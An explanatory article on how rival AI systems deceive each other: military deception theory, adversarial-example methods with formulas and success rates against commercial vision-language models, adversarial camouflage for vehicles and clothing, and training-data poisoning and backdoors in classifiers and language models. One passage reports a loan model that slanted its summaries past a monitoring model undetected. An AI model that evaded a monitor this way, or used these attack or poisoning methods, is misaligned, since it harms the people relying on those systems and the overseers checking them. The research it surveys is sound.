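# How rival AI systems can deceive each other: concealment, false signals and spoofing

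## What does it mean for one AI system to deceive another?

Deception between AI systems happens when one side in a contest manipulates what the other side's software observes, so that the software reaches a false conclusion that benefits the first side. Armies, for example, use AI to look for vehicles in drone footage, and trading firms use it to predict prices from the queue of buy and sell orders in a market. In either setting, a rival benefits if the software misses something real or reports something that is not there. The side that hides things or sends false signals is the deceiver, and the side whose system tries to detect and interpret them is the observer. In most real contests, each side is both deceiver and observer at once.

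Much of the vocabulary for describing deception comes from the study of war. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a study for the CIA, define deception as "the deliberate misrepresentation of reality done to gain a competitive advantage". In their account, a deceiver has three goals, each dependent on the one before: to shape what the target believes, to change what the target does, and to benefit from what the target does. They argue that a deception should be judged by the third goal, though historians often call one successful when it has achieved only the first. Their standard is worth applying to AI systems too, because making a detector misread a picture in a laboratory achieves only the first goal.

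*The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) says that US doctrine normally treats an enemy's surveillance system as a channel to a human commander, whose decision the deception is meant to influence. Ryan and Singer themselves allow that deception may aim at the human mind, the machines people rely on, or both. When software chooses what to strike or places a trade, it is both the channel and the decision-maker.

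### Deception without intentions

The word "deliberate" in the 1980 definition seems awkward when the deceiver is a machine, but animals can deceive without deliberating. Bell and Whaley's *Cheating* (1982) points out that a chameleon misleads predators without thinking about changing colour. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) apply to AI a scale that Mitchell and Thompson devised for animals in 1986. The lowest level is passive deception, as when a stick insect's body fools birds and the insect cannot prevent it. Conditioned deception responds to circumstances but needs no grasp of anyone's beliefs, as when an opossum plays dead under threat. Tactical deception happens because of its expected effect on another's mind. A poker player who bluffs, for example, would play differently if he thought his opponent would call.

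Deception between rival AI systems can occur at any of these levels. A pattern printed on a tank's roof to confuse a detector is passive. A dummy tank that switches on a heater whenever a drone approaches is conditioned. A planning program comes close to the tactical level if it keeps a running estimate of what the enemy's software has inferred and uses that estimate to place its next dummy. The observer's software can make the same mistake in all three cases.

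For this reason, *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines deception by its effects. A signaler emits a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if the action makes sense given the belief, the signaler actually or potentially gains from it, and the belief differs from the signaler's own. The definition does not require intention. It also excludes hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce unfounded statements, because the model gains nothing from the reader's response. The last condition is hard to apply when the signaler is something like a coat of paint, which has no beliefs, but this problem goes away if the whole side, people and equipment together, counts as the signaler.

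The level of deception matters because it helps predict what happens when the observer replaces its detector. A passive trick stops working, whereas a tactical deceiver changes the trick. To tell the levels apart, Smith and colleagues suggest varying what the target believes and checking whether the behaviour changes in response. A dog that whines to be let into the garden, and keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner, has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened.

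The test is harder to apply to AI. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that was rewarded in training for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a second model penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The first model began describing disfavoured applicants more critically, and the second model didn't detect this. Either planning or a simple reflex could produce that result. Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow, but they say only further investigation could settle it.

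### From object to decision

When an enemy drone flies over a tank at the edge of a wood, six stages link the tank to the enemy's response. A deceiver can interfere at each one.

The first is the object itself. The deceiver can drive the tank into a barn, or set up an inflatable one in the open. In 1171, Venetians besieging Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, built a cardboard fort in a position that seemed to threaten the defenders.

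The signal comes next. It is the light, heat, sound or radio energy that travels from the object to the observer, and a deceiver can alter it without changing the object. Bell and Whaley describe a Soviet submarine that was too noisy to travel from Murmansk to Cuba unheard, so it made the whole voyage directly beneath a merchant ship to mask its noise with the ship's. This worked for some time, though not perfectly. A deceiver can also imitate the signal of something that isn't there. Ryan and Singer report that in December 2024, near the Ukrainian village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines and played recorded voices to suggest soldiers where there were none.

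The sensor then turns the signal into numbers. A camera, radar set or satellite-navigation receiver records a good counterfeit signal as accurately as a real one, and sending it a counterfeit is called spoofing. Next, a program called a classifier assigns the numbers to a category such as "tank" or "trees". A detector also reports where in the picture the object is. Deception at this stage uses an input that the sensor records accurately but the classifier puts in the wrong category.

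The observer uses many such detections to estimate what its rival intends. That estimate can be wrong even when every detection is correct. In 1943 the British persuaded the German air defence that bombers sent to attack the German rocket works at Peenemünde were heading for Berlin. The Germans knew that real bombers were coming but were wrong about the destination, so their night fighters went to the wrong place.

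The last stage is the decision to fire, move, buy or wait. Fixed rules are the weak point at this stage. If a system always sends its reserves towards the largest cluster of alarms, a deceiver that knows the rule only needs to produce the largest cluster to control where the reserves go.

Early mistakes carry through to the later stages, which get their information about the tank only from the earlier ones. A long path also makes the deceiver's job harder. Daniel and colleagues traced the human version, in which monitors collect signals, analysts assemble them into indicators of intent, and gatekeepers choose what reaches the commander. A planted signal may arrive as intended, arrive garbled or never arrive, and the analysts may misread it or discard it. An automated path has equivalents for all of these, such as a blurred frame or a score too low to trigger an alarm. Daniel and colleagues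 nevertheless concluded from twentieth-century cases that deception almost always brings some advantage, since the target is eager to find signals and the deceiver is eager to supply them. They also concede that historians can rarely establish how much a deception influenced the enemy's decision, which weakens their conclusion.

### Hiding and showing, confusing and misleading

Two distinctions from the older literature sort most of these tricks. The first, from Bell and Whaley, is between hiding the real and showing the false. They divide hiding into three:

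- Masking blends a thing into its background, as grey paint does for a warship at sea.
- Repackaging makes it look like something else. An armed ship disguised as a small freighter is an example.
- Dazzling is for cases where the observer already knows the thing exists, and it confuses the particulars. When General Patton's Third Army moved north to relieve Bastogne in 1944, its radio traffic was bound to reveal the move, so his planners sent movement orders to five "Third Armies", four of them fictitious.

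Showing has three forms as well. Mimicking copies some feature of a real thing, as a duck call does. Inventing creates a false thing outright, such as a rubber tank or dummy radio traffic. Decoying, in the narrow sense used here, draws attention away from something already discovered, as a bird does when it pretends to have a broken wing and flutters away. Writers on sensors use "decoy" more broadly for any false thing built to be detected as real, so they would also call the rubber tank a decoy.

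Showing something false always involves some hiding, because the deceiver must conceal that it is false, but hiding can usually be done without showing. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) makes the same distinction, calling hiding dissimulation and showing simulation, and notes that deception needs no explicit lie, as when a net hides a tank.

For an automated observer, successful hiding produces a miss and successful showing produces a false alarm. Dazzling fits this scheme only loosely. The Germans, for example, detected Patton's army but could not tell which of the five it was.

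A second distinction, from Daniel and colleagues, is between deception that increases ambiguity for the observer (A-type) and deception that misleads the observer towards one wrong belief (M-type). Plan Bodyguard, which protected the Normandy landings of 1944, was largely A-type. It threatened invasions at points from Scandinavia to the eastern Mediterranean, and the Germans kept troops in Norway and the Balkans that they needed in France. The German deception before the attack on the Soviet Union in 1941 was M-type. The Germans passed off the build-up on the border as an exercise connected with invading Britain, and played on Stalin's conviction that an ultimatum would come first. Daniel and colleagues estimate that Fortitude South, the plan that pointed the Germans to Calais, was only about three-quarters of the way to pure M-type, because German commanders went on guarding other beaches.

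Deceivers prefer M-type deception when possible because it can leave fewer defenders at the real target. Suppose a defender divides its troops among five beaches according to how likely it thinks a landing is at each. If A-type deception makes all five seem equally likely, a fifth of the troops will be at the real landing. If M-type deception makes one wrong beach seem 90% likely and the other four equally likely, only 2.5% will be there. But M-type deception needs a target willing to stake nearly everything on one belief, which prudent commanders seldom do. An M-type plan that falls short tends to turn into an A-type one.

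Confusion alone can still be useful. A US Army manual, as described by the Federation of American Scientists, lists delay, paralysis and forces sent to the wrong place among the effects of confusion. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue that machine learning could generate such confusion automatically.

The two distinctions are independent. Forty dummy tanks, for example, increase ambiguity if they are scattered over a province but mislead if they are parked together near one bridge.

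### Misses, false alarms and the alarm threshold

How easily a deceiver can cause either error depends on how the observer's classifier works. To build one, engineers collect many thousands of pictures and label each "vehicle" or "no vehicle". The classifier is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes in a picture and returns a score, say between 0 and 1. A training program compares the score with the label and slightly adjusts each number to reduce the error, repeating this across the whole collection many times. The engineers then test the classifier on pictures that weren't used in training.

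The function measures whatever pattern in the pictures correlated with the labels. That may be the shape of a turret, tyre tracks, or the colour of the sand in the region where most of the vehicle pictures were taken. A deceiver who finds out which patterns count can remove them from real vehicles or add them to empty ground. The deceiver can even calculate small alterations, known as adversarial examples, that change the category without a person noticing anything wrong.

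Someone has to choose the score above which the system raises an alarm. Raising this threshold cuts false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. No setting removes both errors, because some bushes score higher than some tanks. A better classifier separates the two groups more cleanly, but for a given classifier the right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. A low threshold is sensible if an alarm merely sends a second drone to look, but not if it launches a scarce missile. Some tasks leave little room to choose. The US standards institute NIST (2025) observes that software for spotting anomalies in computer networks needs very low rates of both errors, and that trying to meet both demands leaves the models more open to attack.

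Human analysts face a similar trade-off. Daniel and colleagues cite a survey of ten intelligence windfalls, half of them genuine and half planted. The recipients accepted all five plants and dismissed four of the five genuine ones as too good to be true. Ten cases are too few to establish a rate, but they illustrate how suspicion can lead analysts to reject genuine intelligence without stopping them from accepting plants.

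### A worked example

An invented case puts numbers on this. An observer surveys 1,000 sites, of which 10 hold vehicles. Its detector raises an alarm at 90% of the sites with a vehicle and at 1% of the empty ones. Those figures describe a good detector, and yet about half of its alarms are false. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a site with an alarm $A$ really holds a vehicle $V$:

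$$P(V \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid V)\,P(V)}{P(A \mid V)\,P(V) + P(A \mid \text{not } V)\,P(\text{not } V)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 0.48$$

On average, the detector finds 9 of the 10 vehicles and raises 9.9 false alarms. Vehicles are so rare that 1% of the 990 empty sites is slightly more than 90% of the 10 sites with vehicles.

Now suppose the deceiver places decoys at 40 of the empty sites, and each triggers the detector 90% of the time. The decoys add 36 false alarms to the 9.5 from the 950 sites still empty, so the share of alarms that are real drops to about 17%. If the deceiver instead has no decoys but hides its vehicles well enough to cut the hit rate from 90% to 45%, the observer misses 5.5 of the 10 vehicles on average.

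| Deceiver's action | Vehicles found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Vehicles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9.9 | 48% | 1 |
| 40 decoys | 9 | 45.5 | 17% | 1 |
| Concealment | 4.5 | 9.9 | 31% | 5.5 |
| Both | 4.5 | 45.5 | 9% | 5.5 |

An observer firing ten missiles at randomly chosen alarms would hit 4.8 vehicles on average without deception and 1.7 with decoys. Decoys make each alarm less likely to come from a real vehicle, even though the detector is no worse at finding vehicles.

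Adjusting the threshold is of limited help. Raising it does nothing against decoys that score as high as vehicles, since it discards both alike. Lowering it can recover hidden vehicles but also lets in more false alarms. If the observer gets its hit rate back to 90% by letting the false-alarm rate double to 2%, it finds 9 vehicles again but must sort through about 29 alarms, and the share that are real stays at 31%.

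Decoys are also easier to notice than concealment. If errors at different sites are independent, the undisturbed total of about 19 alarms will typically vary by about 3 from one survey to the next. Decoys raise the total to about 54, which is hard to overlook, while concealment lowers it to about 14, which could be due to chance.

### What the deceiver knows about the detector

The example assumed that the deceiver could build decoys that work 90% of the time. Whether it can depends largely on what it knows about the detector. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and internal design. Few real attackers know that much, and researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test how well a system withstands the worst possible attacker. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals,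 though it may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the design but not the training data.

NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical, because attackers can carry them out through the interfaces that ordinary users have. That holds for a commercial service on the internet, but an army cannot normally submit pictures to its enemy's targeting software. It has to test its decoys against its own detector and hope that the results carry over to the enemy's, a property called transfer. It can also watch how the enemy reacts. If a missile strikes a rubber tank, the deceiver learns that the tank was convincing. Daniel and colleagues call this the feedback loop, and they warn that a target that realises it is being watched can stage its reactions to mislead the original deceiver.

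## How can a classifier be made to misread what it is shown?

A deceiver that has a copy of the observer's classifier can calculate which changes to a picture will make the classifier misread it. The calculation uses the same mathematics as the classifier's training.

Training relies on a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's output is for a given picture. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label. If the picture shows a tank and the classifier puts the chance of "tank" at 95%, the loss is 0.05. If it puts the chance at 5%, the loss is 3.0. To decide how to adjust the classifier's numbers, the training program computes the gradient, a list of how quickly the loss would change if each number rose slightly.

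An attacker leaves those numbers alone and works out the gradient for the pixels instead. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step procedure, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the picture as a list of pixel values, $y$ is its correct label, $\theta$ stands for the classifier's adjustable numbers and $L$ is the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each rate, so every pixel gets brighter or darker by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, whichever raises the loss. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, say "truck", instead computes the loss for "truck" and changes the pixels in the direction that lowers it.

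Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier misread 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of altered ones. The alteration changed each pixel's brightness by a quarter of the range from black to white, which people notice but can still read the digits despite. Photographs need much smaller changes. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for brightness changes of 2 to 32 steps on a 256-step scale.

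The error rate in that survey barely varied, although the largest change was sixteen times the smallest. A likely reason is that the gradient gives the right direction only near the starting picture, so one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

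The short step has size $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ returns any pixel that has changed by more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value to within that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several small pictures. The runs ended at many different altered pictures, but with nearly the same loss. The researchers concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients will seldom do much better, though they couldn't rule out rare, more damaging pictures that the search had missed.

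### Small changes that add up

The simplest classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Changing an input changes the score by that input's weight times the size of the change. An attacker gets the largest total by moving every input as far as allowed, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative to raise the score, or the other way round to lower it. With $n$ inputs, an average absolute weight of $m$ and a limit of $\varepsilon$ per input, the score can move by

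$$\varepsilon \, m \, n = 0.01 \times 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 1.0$$

for a classifier with 1,000 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and a change of at most 0.01 per input. Each input contributes only about 0.001. But if the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic curve, lowering a score from 0.5 to −0.5 takes the probability of "tank" from 62% to 38%.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights in the example have the same absolute size, random changes typically move the score by only about 0.03. A classifier can therefore cope well with dust and camera noise but still fail when an attacker calculates a change of the same size. An attacker can move the score further when there are more inputs, and a colour picture 224 pixels square has about 150,000 inputs.

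Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this is also why deep neural networks fail. Engineers build these networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train, so small effects add up in them too. The success of the one-step method supports this explanation, because the method assumes that the loss rises in a nearly straight line.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly by tracing how a network's output changes along a line from an ordinary picture to its adversarial version. The two pictures lay in different linear regions, and the output changed slope more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one. This rules out strict linearity over the whole distance, but a looser version of the assumption could still hold, in which the output changes slope often but keeps moving the same way overall.

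### Patterns that people do not use

The same change often fools several classifiers that different people trained separately. Goodfellow and colleagues held that linearity explained this too. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that ordinary pictures contain faint patterns that predict the label well but that people don't notice or use. A classifier learns these patterns along with visible features such as ears and tails, and separately trained classifiers are likely to learn similar ones.

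Their definition covers the case of two categories, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that takes in a picture and returns a number. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

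A classifier can be made to misread a picture because it relies on features that are useful but not robust. They help it label ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse them with a change too small to see.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They altered each picture slightly so that a trained classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the picture to match. A picture that plainly showed a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the whole collection looked mislabelled to a person. The researchers then trained a new classifier on this collection and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

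The new classifier got 63.3% right when the researchers had chosen the wrong labels at random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the wrong labels followed a fixed rule, so the visible shapes consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and the new classifier still got 43.7% right. The visible content couldn't have taught it the right answers, so the invisible alterations must have carried real information about the categories. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule.

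Crawford and colleagues also argue that such patterns account for only some adversarial examples. They call the rest "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one trained classifier. To tell the two apart, they trained four more classifiers with the same design and data as the target but different random starting numbers. They counted an alteration as using a pattern in the data if it changed the outputs of all the classifiers, and as a bug if it changed only the target's.

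The mix depended heavily on how much the attacker could change each pixel. When the limit was one step out of 255, about 64% of the successful attacks barely affected the other four classifiers. At eight steps, only 0.2% did. Bugs were also fragile. Crawford and colleagues made a set of pictures that fooled the target but not its siblings, then applied small random rotations, crops and colour shifts. The target then labelled about 86% of them correctly, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept the false label about 95% of the time.

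The two main explanations are more compatible than the dispute between their proponents suggests, since one describes how small changes add up and the other describes what they add up to. It matters more to a deceiver whether an attack exploits a bug or a shared pattern. A bug is of little use against a moving camera or an observer that retrains its classifier. An attack on a shared pattern may still work after the observer replaces its classifier, if it trains the new one on the same kind of pictures.

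### Attacking a classifier through a substitute

A deceiver without a copy of the observer's classifier can use a substitute. It trains its own classifier for the same task or downloads a public one, computes the alteration against it, and sends the altered input to the observer's classifier. This works to the extent that the two classifiers rely on the same patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues found evidence for this link. They trained five network designs on the mislabelled collection, from which the networks could learn only the faint patterns that the original classifier used. Adversarial examples from the original classifier most often fooled the designs that learned best from this collection.

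Much of the recent work attacks vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text. Companies don't publish the internals of their commercial models, so an outsider has to rely on transfer. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which includes GPT-5.4 among its targets, reports that plain transfer works less well on commercial models than on open ones, because the commercial models differ more from the available substitutes. *ADVEDM* (2025) attacks models that steer robots, and its two methods lost roughly 20% and 30% of their success rate when the attacker had no knowledge of the target.

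Attackers recover some of the loss by computing the alteration on several substitutes at once, which favours patterns that many models share. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, combined eight open image encoders. They also covered parts of each picture in turn, asked a model to describe what was left, and concentrated the alteration on the parts whose removal changed the description most. An attack succeeded if the target described a scene they had chosen in advance, such as rusty metal in water instead of a duck.

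They tested 100 pairs of pictures on each of three commercial models. The table shows success rates for the version of the attack that queried the target model itself, about 121 times per picture.

| Model | Up to 4 steps per pixel (of 255) | Up to 8 steps | Up to 16 steps | 16 steps, strict scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26% | 82% | 97% | 45% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 11% | 46% | 85% | 40% |
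| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | at most 5% | 70% | 11% |

The headline rate of 97% depends on lenient scoring. A second language model rated how closely the target's description matched the intended scene, and a rating of 0.3 out of 1 counted as success. The last column requires 0.7. Three human judges mostly agreed with the lenient scores, so the models were describing the wrong scene, but their descriptions often matched the intended one only loosely. A loose match is enough for a deceiver that only wants the target to miss the real scene, but the last column is a better guide for one trying to plant a specific false report.

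The version that queried an open model instead of the target still reached 93%, 81% and 64% at 16 steps. This version is closer to what an army could do against an enemy's software.

How much better Claude Sonnet 4.6 resists than the other models depends on the attack. An earlier method without the questioning step succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-5 and 9% of the time on Claude. Adding the step made almost no difference on GPT-5 but raised the rate on Claude to 70%. A low success rate for one attack is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist another.

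The same caution applies to a result in *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), in which models had to judge whether a picture and a caption matched. One attack, computed on a single small open model, fooled GPT-4.1 Nano and Mini about 69% of the time, and the newer GPT-5 Nano and Mini only about 33% and 47%. But the stronger attack fooled the full GPT-5 almost every time.

Attacks also appear more successful when any error counts. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026), an attack computed on one open model succeeded about 68% of the time on Claude 3.5 and 67% on GPT-4o, both older models. To succeed, the attack only had to make the model's description differ enough from what the picture showed.

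### From a picture file to a painted vehicle

In all of these experiments the attacker edited the image file, but a deceiver in the field can change only the object. Because the camera's angle, its distance from the object and the lighting all vary, a pattern computed for one photograph usually fails in the next.

The standard remedy, expectation over transformation, is to compute one pattern that works on average over many viewing conditions. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, work on camouflage for cars and state the problem in roughly this form:

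$$\min_{T}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\Big[\,L\big(F(R(T, c) + B)\big)\Big]$$

$T$ is the pattern, $B$ is the background, $F$ is the detector, and $c$ is one set of conditions (the camera's elevation angle, direction and distance, and the lighting). A graphics program $R$ draws the painted car under those conditions. The loss $L$ is high when the detector finds the car. At each step, the attacker's program draws the car under randomly chosen conditions, runs the detector, and traces the gradient back through the detector and the graphics program to the paint. It then adjusts the colours slightly and repeats.

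The loss has to change as well, because a detector gives confidence scores to many overlapping boxes instead of returning a single label. It reports the boxes that score above a threshold. To hide a car, the pattern must push every box that covers it below the threshold, since the detector still reports the car if even one box stays above. The attacker therefore minimises the confidence scores, often starting with the highest. A decoy seems easier in this respect, since it needs only one box above the threshold.

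A pattern optimised to fool a detector on average can still fail under some conditions. If a drone circles a car and takes 36 pictures, a pattern that hides the car in 32 of them has a success rate of 89%, but the drone has still detected the car four times. To address this, Lou and colleagues had their program search for the conditions under which the pattern did worst and concentrate on those. They also replaced the crude lighting of driving simulators with a more realistic model of how light falls on paint. The gain over the best earlier method was modest for a much more elaborate procedure. They report a further drop of about 6% in the detector's average precision, a measure that combines misses and false alarms, both in simulation and on physical objects.

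Adversarial patterns transfer between detectors less easily when painted on an object than when added to an image file. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, observe that camouflage computed against one detector often loses most of its effect against an unfamiliar one. Using several substitute detectors helps, but their gradients can conflict. Following one might lighten a patch on a car door, while following another would darken it. Such conflicts weaken a painted attack more than a digital one, because an attacker can alter the pixels of each image separately, but one set of colours on a car has to work for every view and every detector.

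Liu and colleagues measure the conflict by the angle between the gradients. They choose detectors whose gradients are neither so similar that they add little to one another nor so opposed that they cancel out. They then rotate the conflicting parts of the gradients into compatible directions before combining them.

Kurakin and colleagues first showed that adversarial pictures could still work after being printed and photographed. Thys and colleagues later used a printed patch to hide people from YOLO, a widely used family of detectors. Flat patches fail when the viewer moves to the side, so researchers turned to covering whole vehicles. In 2022, the research organisation RAND tested how much of the effect survives outdoors.

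### Corrupting what the classifier learns from

A deceiver can also act earlier, by planting false or altered examples in the data that the observer will use to train its classifier. This is called data poisoning. The deceiver doesn't need to break into the observer's computers if the observer collects its data from the internet or from footage of the deceiver's own vehicles and bases.

The most useful kind of training-data tampering for a deceiver installs a hidden trigger, also known as a backdoor. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a classifier of American road signs on pictures that included stop signs with a small sticker, mislabeled as speed limit signs. The classifier read ordinary stop signs correctly but misread stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs. Ordinary tests don't reveal such a trigger, because the test pictures don't contain it. The deceiver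 can therefore leave it unused for years, until a single misreading matters most.

An attacker may need about the same number of documents to poison a large language model as a small one, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data, each with a rare phrase just before gibberish. A successfully poisoned model wrote gibberish whenever the phrase appeared and behaved normally otherwise.

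About 250 documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With only 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 word fragments, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the attack had required even 0.1%, the attacker would have had to plant 260 million word fragments. More clean text probably doesn't help because the phrase hardly ever appears in it, so the model sees almost nothing that would correct what it learned from the planted documents.

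Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, and they don't know whether the same number of documents would teach a more complicated behaviour, such as writing subtly faulty code. They also don't know whether the pattern holds for models with more than 13 billion adjustable numbers, and the largest commercial models probably have far more. The attacker still has to get the documents past any filtering by the developer. The experiment used text, so we can't tell from it how many false pictures would put a trigger into a vehicle detector.

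### Cloaked images as a contest between learning systems

Artists who object to companies training image generators on their work have openly used poisoning. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), at the University of Chicago, built *Nightshade*, a program that alters a picture before the artist publishes it. For example, it changes the pixels in a picture of a dog so that an image encoder, the part of a generator that turns pictures into numbers, returns values typical of a cat. People still see a dog, and the caption still says "dog". A generator that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when asked for dogs.

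Shan and colleagues reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt how Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator, responds to one such request. So few are enough because even a very large training set has relatively few pictures of any one subject.

The companies can respond by training a system of their own to remove the alterations. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) did this with *LightShed*. They ran cloaking tools on ordinary pictures, then used the cloaked and uncloaked versions to train a network to predict what the tool had added, so that they could subtract it. LightShed recognised pictures treated with Nightshade 99.98% of the time. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) studied Glaze, a related tool that disguises an artist's style, and two similar programs. It found that simpler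 steps, such as enlarging the picture with standard software, were enough to get round the protection.

The companies have an advantage because they move second. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) made this point earlier about tools that cloak photographs of faces, in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. Once someone has downloaded a cloaked picture, its owner can't improve the cloak on that copy, but the downloader can keep it until there is a better tool for removing the cloak. A new version of the cloaking tool protects only pictures published after its release.

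Military deceivers are in a somewhat better position. They can repaint a vehicle, and old footage of it becomes less useful as the vehicle moves. They can also keep their software secret. Anyone can download Nightshade, so Foerster and colleagues could make as many training pairs as they liked.

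## Do these tricks work on real vehicles, drones and battlefields?

Adversarial patterns work on real objects, but less often than on image files. In the tests published so far, they have worked mostly from a few tens of metres away. Researchers have fooled detectors and tracking software with patterned model cars, clothes and umbrellas. There is much less public evidence about full-sized military vehicles tested against the software that armies use.

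### Model cars and patterned clothes

The clearest vehicle result of 2026 comes from a test on a 1:18 scale model car. Liu and colleagues printed their camouflage on matte film, covered the model with it, and photographed it from various angles and distances in different surroundings. They counted a success whenever a detector's confidence score for "car" fell below 50%.

The camouflage succeeded 65.7% of the time against the four detectors the researchers had used to compute it. It succeeded 72.8% of the time against other detectors that use convolutional networks, which analyse an image by combining information from small neighbourhoods of pixels, and 70.6% against vision transformers, which compare patches from across the whole image. The pattern did worst against the detectors it was built to fool, probably because the researchers chose those four to be as unlike one another as possible,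 which made them hard to fool with one pattern. All three rates were about 10 percentage points lower than in the driving simulator where the team developed the camouflage.

A camera 2 metres from a scale model has the same view as a camera 36 metres from a real car. But there are only 2 metres of air in between, so the test leaves out haze and dust, and the clean model leaves out mud. The simulated camera was never more than 40 metres from the car. The detectors were publicly available, whereas an army would train its own on pictures of military vehicles and keep the design secret.

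The scoring rule also makes the camouflage look more effective than it is. An observer that sends a second drone to check anything scoring above 30% would still check a car that scored 45%. A surveillance drone also takes many pictures, so a success rate of 70% per picture would rarely keep a car hidden for long.

In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed a pattern for a shirt and trousers that would hide the wearer from drones. They added a term to the loss that pulls the colours towards standard military ones, so that the pattern would not be obvious to people. In digital tests, the results depended heavily on which detector the attacker used as a substitute for the target. A pattern computed on one detector made that detector miss the person 93% of the time, and seven others 40% to 96% of the time. A pattern computed on a different detector did worse, making that detector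 miss the person 67% of the time and the rest 14% to 79% of the time.

Yan and colleagues then printed the first pattern on real clothes and filmed a wearer from a drone. They report that the pattern kept working as the person moved and the distance changed, though they give the success rates only in a chart. During training, their simulated camera was angled down at the person by no more than 18 degrees, so they did not optimise the pattern for the view from a drone hovering almost overhead.

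*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes camouflage clothing patterned with small tiles. A program adjusts the shapes on each tile and chooses where it goes, so that if a fold in the cloth hides part of the pattern, other parts should still work. The average success rate across several detectors was 86.2%, but that figure comes from a computer-generated person pasted into street photographs. The team also made the clothes and tested them outdoors. Some of the researchers are at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, which shows military interest in such patterns but not whether any army has issued them.

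### RAND's Red and Blue

The main sceptical study is an older one from 2022, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND assessed how much such attacks should worry the US Department of Defense. They organised the study around an imagined contest in which Blue, the US side, is looking for a valuable piece of Red's equipment. Blue has aerial cameras, imaging radar and intercepted radio traffic, and far too much data for people to go through. Software therefore searches the data and combines the results, and people check only what it flags.

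Red can hide the equipment or flood Blue with decoys, but the study covers only hiding. It also assumes that Red can deceive Blue only by altering physical objects or its own transmissions. If Red could break into Blue's network and edit the images, it could do far more damage than causing a misreading.

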